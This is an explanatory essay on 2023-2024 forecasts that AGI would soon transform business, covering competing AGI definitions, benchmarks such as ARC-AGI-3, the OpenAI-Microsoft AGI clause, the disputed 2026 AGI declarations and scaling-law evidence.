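# Predictions around 2024 that AGI would soon dominate business and the economy, and the evidence for them

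## What was claimed about AGI and business in 2023 and 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the range of mental work that people can do. In 2023 and 2024, several company heads, investors and commentators predicted that AGI would arrive soon and take over much of the economy. A few named 2024, but most named a year between 2025 and 2030. They defined AGI differently and gave different reasons for their dates.

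The predictions followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text, in November 2022, and of a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both are based on large language models, which are neural networks, or mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the network on a very large body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next word, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right word more likely. People then rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. The speed of improvement surprised many observers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 213 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers, in the bottom tenth of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298, which OpenAI estimated was in the top tenth.

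Investors responded quickly. Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023. On 1 March 2024 the market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached $2 trillion, according to Business Day (2024).

The prediction that AGI will dominate business combines three claims: that AI can do the work (capability), that organisations will use it for the work (deployment), and that output, jobs or the structure of markets will change greatly as a result (transformation). A model may be able to draft a sound contract years before law firms let it do so, and law firms may use it every day without much change in the price of legal advice or the number of lawyers. An exam score is evidence about capability, but it provides little evidence about deployment or transformation.

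### The dated predictions

David Shapiro, who comments on AI on YouTube, set one of the earliest deadlines. In 2023 he predicted AGI by September 2024.

In April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, told Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (the end of 2025). He predicted that it would be smarter than every human on earth within five years, and said an easing chip shortage could speed progress. He had previously given 2029 as the date for full AGI (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He gave no test for "smarter" in the prediction, so people could argue indefinitely about whether it came true.

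Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two forecasts, the second for a far more capable system. In August 2023 he told an interviewer that within two or three years a model might seem, over an hour's conversation, like "a generally well educated human". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described "powerful AI", a term he preferred to AGI, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei wrote that it might arrive "as early as 2026" but could also take far longer. He treated its effects as a separate question, and discussed what would happen in the five to ten years after it existed. He expected progress to be limited at first because laboratory experiments take time, some questions lack data,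 and laws and habits constrain people. Intelligence would then gradually find ways around these limits. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he still forecast powerful AI in one to two years.

The longest argument for an early date came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. The first, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Near the end he writes more firmly, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", but almost immediately warns of large error bars. He also defines AGI inconsistently, in one passage as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and in another as one that could automate basically every job that people can do remotely. He connects the two by predicting that once AI can do AI research, automated researchers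 will solve whatever problems remain.

Aschenbrenner also gave a reason to expect rapid deployment, which few others did. Firms have to rebuild their routines to use an ordinary chatbot, and this is slow. By 2027 he expected an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to serve as a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a firm like a new employee, read the documents, message colleagues and spend weeks completing a project on its own. Because firms would have to change so little to use it, it might arrive before they had made full use of weaker models, and the economic gain could come suddenly. He allowed that regulation or social choice could slow the change in medicine and law. The argument depends on an agent being able to pick up a firm's unwritten context, which Aschenbrenner thought should be possible. He gave the coding agent Devin as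 an early example, but said he did not know how well it worked in practice.

Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularised the term AGI, said in early 2024 that a superintelligent AGI would arrive within three to eight years, probably by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. In October 2023, Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. By AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of mental tasks people typically do. He repeated this estimate in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), this time for what he called minimal AGI.

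By the end of 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was saying that AGI was four or five years away. OpenAI has long defined AGI, according to TIME, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In an interview for a business book, Altman said it would arrive in "5 years, give or take, maybe slightly longer", though he added that no one knew exactly when. He also said that AGI would handle "95% of what marketers use agencies, strategists, and creative professionals for", almost instantly and at almost no cost.

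Answering a question at a Stanford forum on 1 March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that when AGI would arrive depended on how it was defined. *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024), a Reuters report, describes his answer. If AGI meant passing human tests, it would come soon. If the industry were given a list of every test imaginable, Huang said, "I'm guessing in five years we'll do well on every single one". By other definitions, AGI might be much further off, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, a write-up by the forum's host, SIEPR, reports his prediction that AI will be able to "pass every test a human takes" in as little as five years, but omits that he was guessing and that the date depended on the definition of AGI.

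The oldest prediction was from the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. In June 2024 he wrote to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, to correct a report that he had changed the date. He still defined AGI as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and still expected it by 2029, according to Marcus (2024). In October 2023 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said AGI would come within ten years and would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity together.

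| Speaker | Said in | Deadline | What would exist by then | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | 2023 | September 2024 | AGI | Capability |
| Amodei | August 2023 | 2025 to 2026 | A model that seems like an educated person for an hour | Capability |
| Musk | April 2024 | End of 2025 | AI smarter than any one person | Capability |
| Amodei | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | AI smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Capability, with transformation over the next 5 to 10 years |
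| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2027 | AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job, or all remote work | Capability and deployment |
| Goertzel | Early 2024 | 2027 to 2032 | Superintelligent AGI | Capability |
| Legg | October 2023 | 2028, at 50% | AI that does typical human mental tasks | Capability |
| Altman | 2023 | About 2028 | AI better than people at most valuable work | Capability; for marketing, transformation |
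| Huang | March 2024 | 2029 | AI that does well on every human test | Capability |
| Kurzweil | June 2024 | 2029 | AI that does any mental task an educated person can | Capability |
| Son | October 2023 | 2033 | AI ten times as intelligent as humanity | Capability |

Most of these claims are about capability alone. Many writers in the trade press read them as forecasts about business, which required added assumptions about how capability would affect business.

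### Did Altman predict AGI for 2025?

Altman did not set a date for AGI in the remark that people often cite as his forecast of AGI in 2025. He made the remark in an interview with Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, which appeared in November 2024. At the end, the interviewer asked what he was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. Altman briefly mentioned AGI, then the child he was expecting, which he said excited him more than anything ever had. Earlier in the interview, he had spoken about the subject at more length, saying that OpenAI basically knew what to do but that building AGI would "still take a huge amount of work" and would "take a while".

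Sam Altman's blog post "Reflections", published in January 2025, revived the idea that AGI would arrive that year. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In the next sentence he forecast that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". VentureBeat (2025) noted that the post gave no date for AGI. Others combined the two statements, including TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025), which also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Later that month, as rumours spread that OpenAI already had AGI, Altman told enthusiasts to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025).

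### Business writing

Articles for managers tended to drop the hedges and add economic consequences. Robb (2024), in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, took the Y Combinator remark as a forecast of AGI by 2025. He defined AGI unusually strictly, as AI that does all of an organisation's work independently, such as running a supermarket with no human managers. His evidence was Altman's remark, and by the last paragraph he doubted that anyone would build AGI in a year, "or maybe even 10". *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions*, Marketing AI Institute's article on Amodei's essay, describes him as "confidently" predicting a future that could begin in 2026, although he had written that everything he was saying could very easily be wrong.

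Other writers made the economic claim directly. In March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, Little (2023) called the question of when AGI would arrive irrelevant because existing models were enough to cause massive disruption. He predicted that this disruption would be "an inescapable reality, personal not abstract" for nearly everyone before the end of 2024, relying on his impression of the new models and the debate around them. Two years later, in *This Technology Will Redefine Business by 2027*, Cankaya (2025) told readers of *Entrepreneur* that AGI would "fundamentally transform how companies operate by 2027". Cankaya, a marketing vice president at the chip maker Intel, supported this with his two decades in the industry, an executive's reply to his LinkedIn newsletter and a thought experiment about a machine that learns to make coffee. He did not explain why he chose 2027, and neither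 he nor Robb cites a measurement of any firm before and after it adopted AI.

Many people in business had more modest expectations. *Predictions from top investors on AI in 2024* (Mathews, 2024) collected forecasts from readers of *Fortune*'s newsletter for investors, which printed them on 3 January 2024. Pegah Ebrahimi of FPV Ventures predicted "a year of reckoning" in which some highly valued startups would go bankrupt or sell for a fraction of their price. Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures expected AI companies to lose customers as firms cut their experimental budgets. Simon Wu of Cathay Innovation said generative AI would not prove to be a silver bullet that disrupts every process, and Rob Rueckert of Sorenson Capital thought many would notice the gap between what AI could do and what they hoped for.

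Among the optimists, James Luo of CapitalG forecast more than $200 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2024. The boldest forecast about jobs came from Mark Sherman of Telstra Ventures, who expected Google, Meta and Microsoft to have roughly 10% fewer employees in five years. AGI does not appear in any of the printed answers. Most of these people were deciding which startups to fund that year, and customer budgets mattered more to that decision than when AGI would arrive.

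### The evidence the speakers offered

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on two trends: the computing power behind the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. He estimated that together they would multiply effective computing power by about 100,000 in the four years after GPT-4, roughly as much as in the four years before it. The earlier increase had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4), so a second one might take them to the level of an expert. He said the main risk to the forecast was a shortage of new text to train on, and he admitted that the comparison with schoolchildren was highly imperfect. The forecast still depends heavily on that comparison, because it links computing power to the ability to do a job. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*,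 objected that the essay relies on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

Goertzel cited the recent growth of narrower AI systems and Kurzweil's view that technology in general advances exponentially. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a sceptical blog post, replied that some technologies stall; airliners, for example, have not become faster in fifty years. Goertzel also cited his own software project, OpenCog Hyperon, which joins many specialised systems into one. The post called this his most persuasive point because it concerned an actual design, but no one yet knew whether general intelligence would emerge from the combination. Goertzel conceded that it might take a quantum computer with a million qubits.

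Huang based his argument on exams, noting that AI could already pass those in law but still struggled with some medical specialities. Altman argued that OpenAI knew which steps came next. A column in the business newsletter Every about Aschenbrenner's essays urged sceptical investors to take early AGI seriously because the biggest companies were acting as if it were coming, and cited Microsoft's plans for a $100 billion supercomputer. Spending on that scale shows that someone believes the forecast enough to pay for it, but it is weaker as independent confirmation because the forecasts helped attract the money.

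### How much company leaders' word is worth

Much of the case rested on testimony from people who run AI companies, which deserves attention because they see models before anyone else does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. When Altman wrote "Reflections", his company was testing o3, a model trained to reason through problems in steps. But a lead of some months helps much more with a forecast for the coming year than with one for 2028 or 2029. Early access also shows them what a model can do, but gives them little evidence of how fast a bank or a hospital will reorganise around it.

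The leaders also gain when others believe them. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, observed that such predictions helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". Kersting thought even warnings of danger served the companies, because if a technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate, everyone depends on the firm that has it. Musk was trying to raise billions for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion when he brought forward his predicted date for AGI. Huang's company sells the chips used for AI. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*,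 though the fund also exposes him to losses if he is wrong. Amodei wrote that AI companies praising AI can come across as propagandists, and gave this as a reason for having said so little about its benefits.

One reply is that the belief often came before the job. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies pursuing them. The clearest case is Legg, who wrote on his blog in December 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028. Kurzweil published his date of 2029 in 1999, when there was no AI boom to profit from, although he had books to sell. A stake in the industry also doesn't determine what a person will say. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was also spending heavily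 on AI, said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

This is a fair answer to the charge of insincerity, but it does less to show that the dates are right. If optimists found AI companies and doubters stay away, founders agree partly because of who became a founder, and ten of them saying 2028 should count for much less than ten independent opinions. Self-interest is also a stronger reason to doubt some speakers than others. Musk's date moved four years closer while he was looking for investors, whereas Legg's has hardly moved since 2009. But Legg chose his date before he had seen anything inside DeepMind, so it gains little from the privileged access that makes leaders worth hearing.

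## What "AGI" means in these claims

Forecasters who named the same year for AGI often defined it differently. Altman and Legg both pointed to about 2028, but Altman's company defines AGI by how much valuable work a system can do, while Legg defines it by the mental tasks people can typically do, whether or not anyone pays for them.

Such differences can decide whether AGI already exists, as Aguilera Briones showed in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim passed under only one of five families of definition, the one that counts performance on tasks. It failed under those that use levels of ability, human psychological tests or efficiency of learning. Aguilera Briones could not judge it under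 the economic definition, because evidence that AI could replace workers was missing. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another judge might score the claim differently.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI defined AGI in its April 2018 Charter as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and it still uses that wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

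An imaginary economy of 100 workers shows how much depends on the answer. It has 30 clerks who earn $40,000 a year, 20 lawyers who earn $120,000, and 50 carers and builders who earn $40,000. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at everything a clerk does, at the work that takes up 80% of a lawyer's hours (research and drafting, but not appearing in court), and at the paperwork that takes up 20% of a carer's or builder's hours.

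| What "most" counts | All 100 workers | Clerks and lawyers only |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work the system does better | 56%: pass | 92%: pass |
| Jobs it can do in full | 30%: fail | 60%: pass |
| Wages paid for jobs it can do in full | 21%: fail | 33%: fail |

The system passes if we count hours of work, because it does the work of 30 clerks, 16 lawyers and 10 carers or builders, which is 56 out of 100. It fails if we count whole jobs, because it can fully replace only the 30 clerks. If we leave out physical work, it passes on whole jobs, since clerks are 30 of the 50 desk workers. But it still fails on wages, because the clerks earn only $1.2 million of the desk workers' $3.6 million.

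The Charter's definition includes physical work. Aschenbrenner limited one of his definitions to jobs that people can do remotely, which makes it much easier to meet. The Charter also sets no limit on cost, so a system that did better legal work than a lawyer at ten times the price would count. A system that failed the test on whole jobs could still reduce employment, because a firm that can hand over 80% of its lawyers' hours may need far fewer lawyers.

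The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also noticed that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. In the imaginary economy, if automation pushed the clerks' pay down to almost nothing, the share of wages in jobs the system can do would fall from 21% towards zero, even though the system had not changed. Anyone applying the Charter would therefore first have to choose which year's work and wages to count.

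### Levels of ability

Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and six colleagues published Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework in 2023. It separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from breadth (the range of tasks it can do). A chess engine outperforms every human player but has almost no breadth.

The framework has five levels of performance. At the first, Emerging, a system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). At the second, Competent, it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. This standard is much higher than the 50th percentile of all adults. For example, a Competent translation system must be at least as good as the median translator, while most people could not translate a page.

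The framework classes a system's breadth as either narrow or general. "Competent AGI", the stage closest to what most people had meant by AGI, therefore requires a system to match the median skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required. The definition covers only capability, so a system that could substitute for human labour can qualify even if nobody uses it.

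Aguilera Briones reports that the framework classed leading language models as Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that it classed them as Competent narrow AI. Both can be true of the same model, because it may write short essays as well as a skilled adult and still be weak at most other things.

In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees, and they proposed five levels of it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google researchers published in 2026, two and a half years after Google's own levels of AGI, found that existing tests covered too little of human cognition and lacked sound comparisons with people. It proposed a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match and a method for testing them.

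Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks people typically do. It need not match a skilled professional at anything, but a system that failed at something almost everyone can do would not qualify. Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is a harder standard to meet if it includes what the most gifted people can do. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* gives both descriptions but explains only the company's.

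Amodei's "powerful AI", which would surpass Nobel Prize winners and run as millions of fast copies, is far more demanding. A system with the right abilities would not meet this standard until its owner had enough computing power to run it on that scale. Some forecasters use a similar standard without the copies or the speed, which Sarma and colleagues describe as AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks, including learning new skills. A forecast of powerful AI in 2028 is a much stronger claim than a forecast of minimal AGI in 2028, although journalists report both as "AGI by 2028".

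### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical measure of AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult", which is close to Kurzweil's wording. Its 33 authors include the sceptic Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of its dangers.

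Hendrycks and colleagues based their method on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists identified these abilities over more than a century by studying large collections of mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of them, gave each 10% of the total score, and adapted tests made for people. They define AGI as a score of 100%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
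|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to continually learn new information and keep it. A system without this ability could score 90%, and the remaining points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that AI had covered 57% of the way to AGI, and the rise from 27% to 57% can't reliably be extrapolated to an arrival date.

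Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they call the result "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The score measures abilities that well-educated people commonly have. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so a system could get a perfect score without having learned a profession.

### The ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued in 2019 that task performance doesn't measure this, because a high test score shows skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

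Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human standard for each game is the second-best result among ten first-time players. To score a level, the human's number of actions is divided by the AI's and the result is squared, with a maximum of 100%. If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%, so trying everything at random scores almost nothing. People solved all 135 games, while the leading models all scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

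An experiment with Duke University illustrates Chollet's distinction. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 software they had written by hand for one of the games, and the model scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. The high score reflected the researchers' understanding of the first game, which did not carry over to the second.

This definition is more relevant to business than the abstract games make it appear, because Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" would need the same ability in order to learn a firm's unwritten context.

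### Survey terms and transformative AI

Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is much stricter than the Charter's because it covers every task, and it also adds a condition about cost. An older survey used the same name for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much weaker standard, so HLMI dates from different surveys may not be comparable.

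The same surveys ask about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The word "could" suggests that capability is enough, so FAOL would have arrived even if society kept human judges or priests whom machines were able to replace. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe FAOL as requiring deployment as well as capability. The experts' median dates for HLMI and FAOL are decades apart, even though a machine able to do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

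Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean the economy growing ten times faster. If annual growth rose from 3% to 30%, an economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

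Evidence that a system is transformative would have to come from economic statistics after people had put it to use, not from laboratory tests. A narrow system that greatly sped up scientific research could qualify, even if it did not resemble a human mind. Predictions that AGI will dominate business come closest to this definition, although the people who made them usually cited evidence about capability.

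### AGI in the Microsoft contract

For almost seven years, the definition of AGI also affected how OpenAI and Microsoft divided money and rights. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, as Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The only public definition was in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so the vague word "most" in the Charter's definition was a commercial risk for both.

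In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The agreement became public in December 2024, when The Information reported it.

A profit threshold is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but it measures commercial success rather than ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot with very limited abilities, while a system that could do any job might earn far less if competitors offered similar ones cheaply. People could also dispute whether the threshold had been met, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits, and judging that before the money arrived would require a forecast.

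The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI. The result mattered less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. But if the panel confirmed AGI, the revenue-sharing agreement would end, and if it did so before the end of 2030, Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to use.

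On 27 April 2026 the two companies dropped the clause without having settled what AGI meant. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the renegotiation began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service.

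### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the clause disappeared. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Brockman went further in an interview, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

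Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. He added that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

He had made a similar announcement earlier in 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. By AGI he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. His 2024 forecast was about AI passing every human test. An agent could create one hit app without being able to run a company or pass a medical exam, so his declarations do not confirm that forecast.

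A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, examined the case for Astra in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI or specified a test or standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. It compares Astra's results with many proposed tests, including some that a language model alone could never take. The Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

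Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

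Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher figure to the added software. Chollet's own rule is more generous. In a dispute about an earlier OpenAI model, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives his reasons). Keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history are general settings of this kind. A human player also remembers what she was thinking one move ago, so 99.9% seems a fair measure of the system a business would use. Even the lower score was far above the results in March, when no model had reached 1%.

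Neither score establishes AGI by ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill a human can learn, and ARC Prize warned against treating a perfect score as proof. The test also measures efficiency by the number of moves in a game and does not count prior training. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who developed the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. By that standard, Astra learns far less efficiently than a person, even if it makes few moves.

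The evidence at launch was weaker for the Charter's definition. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The result was still missing on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A high score would have strengthened the case but not settled it, because GDPval consists of single assignments and most jobs last months or years.

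That month, OpenAI also reported that an internal model stronger than Astra had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society rightly kept this result separate, because almost every definition of AGI concerns the range of a single system's abilities. Owning several specialised systems does not by itself mean that a company has built a general one.

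CNA reported on 16 September that Legg thought it premature to say AGI had been achieved and stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, so he had some reason to play down its success, just as Huang had a reason to celebrate a customer's. But minimal AGI is one of the least demanding definitions in use, so his objection is harder to dismiss than one from someone whose definition requires AI to win Nobel Prizes.

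Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that AGI arrived years before Astra. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely write, but they were general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and Legg work for the same parent company and can study the same models. They disagree about whether breadth alone is enough for AGI or whether a system must also reach a human level across that breadth, and a better benchmark would not resolve this.

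### Is AGI a milestone?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that these disputes matter less than they seem to, because AGI is not a milestone. They wrote that businesses and governments have no reason to act on a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

Their argument starts with the atomic bomb as an example of a clear milestone. Its makers could see at once that it worked, and its use helped end a war quickly. People often expect AGI to be as obvious and its effects as immediate.

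Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the arrival of AGI would not be obvious, because no particular level of ability has special significance. Whether a system "outperforms humans" depends on which tasks and which humans are chosen. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it AGI, and under some definitions they had a reasonable case.

They also deny that the effects would be immediate. AI changes the economy only when organisations use it, and before that people have to develop useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and settle legal questions. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and it would still have to happen for a system that everyone accepted as AGI.

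Their last premise explains why the definitions keep multiplying. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by properties of the system, and those properties do not determine the effects, which also depend heavily on how people use the system. It follows that nobody can tell at release whether a system will transform the economy, and that people can recognise AGI, in any sense that matters, only in hindsight.

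The events of September 2026 fit this argument but are a weak test of it, because many researchers denied that Astra was AGI and so would not have expected its release to have the effects of AGI. A formal declaration of AGI six months earlier would have required the expert panel to rule on it and could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. But those consequences would have come from the contract, and declaring the same model AGI after 27 April would have had neither of them.

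The premise about slow adoption is the most open to challenge. Sarma and colleagues accept that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, but doubt AI has to be as slow. Software can reach customers almost instantly through the cloud, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

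The number of users is weak evidence here, because a person can open a ChatGPT account in a minute without changing how her employer works. A more serious reply is that AI may help with its own adoption. Much of what delays adoption is mental work, such as connecting old computer systems, writing training material and redesigning procedures. Unlike electric motors, which could not rearrange a factory, a system that met the Charter's definition could do much of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison is therefore much stronger for present-day chatbots than for the machines that Aschenbrenner and Amodei described. Some delays would remain, because regulators, courts and customers need time to decide what to trust.

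Automated AI research also casts doubt on the premise that no level of ability is special. Some forecasters define AGI as a system that can do all or nearly all of the work of developing AI. Such a system could matter before it spread through the economy, because a few AI companies could use it to build better systems, which could then speed up the research further. If this feedback were strong, reaching that threshold would be a milestone, though perhaps only the companies' staff could see it. Banks and hospitals would still have to adopt the resulting systems.

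## Evidence from computing power and benchmark trends

Most technical arguments that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s started from compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Models had improved steadily as companies used more compute, and companies planned to use far more. Since 2025, many forecasters have preferred a more direct measure, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

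### Scaling laws

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan found that loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training text and its compute grow. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

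L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The loss stays above 1.69 however much compute is used, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The compute needed is proportional to N times D.

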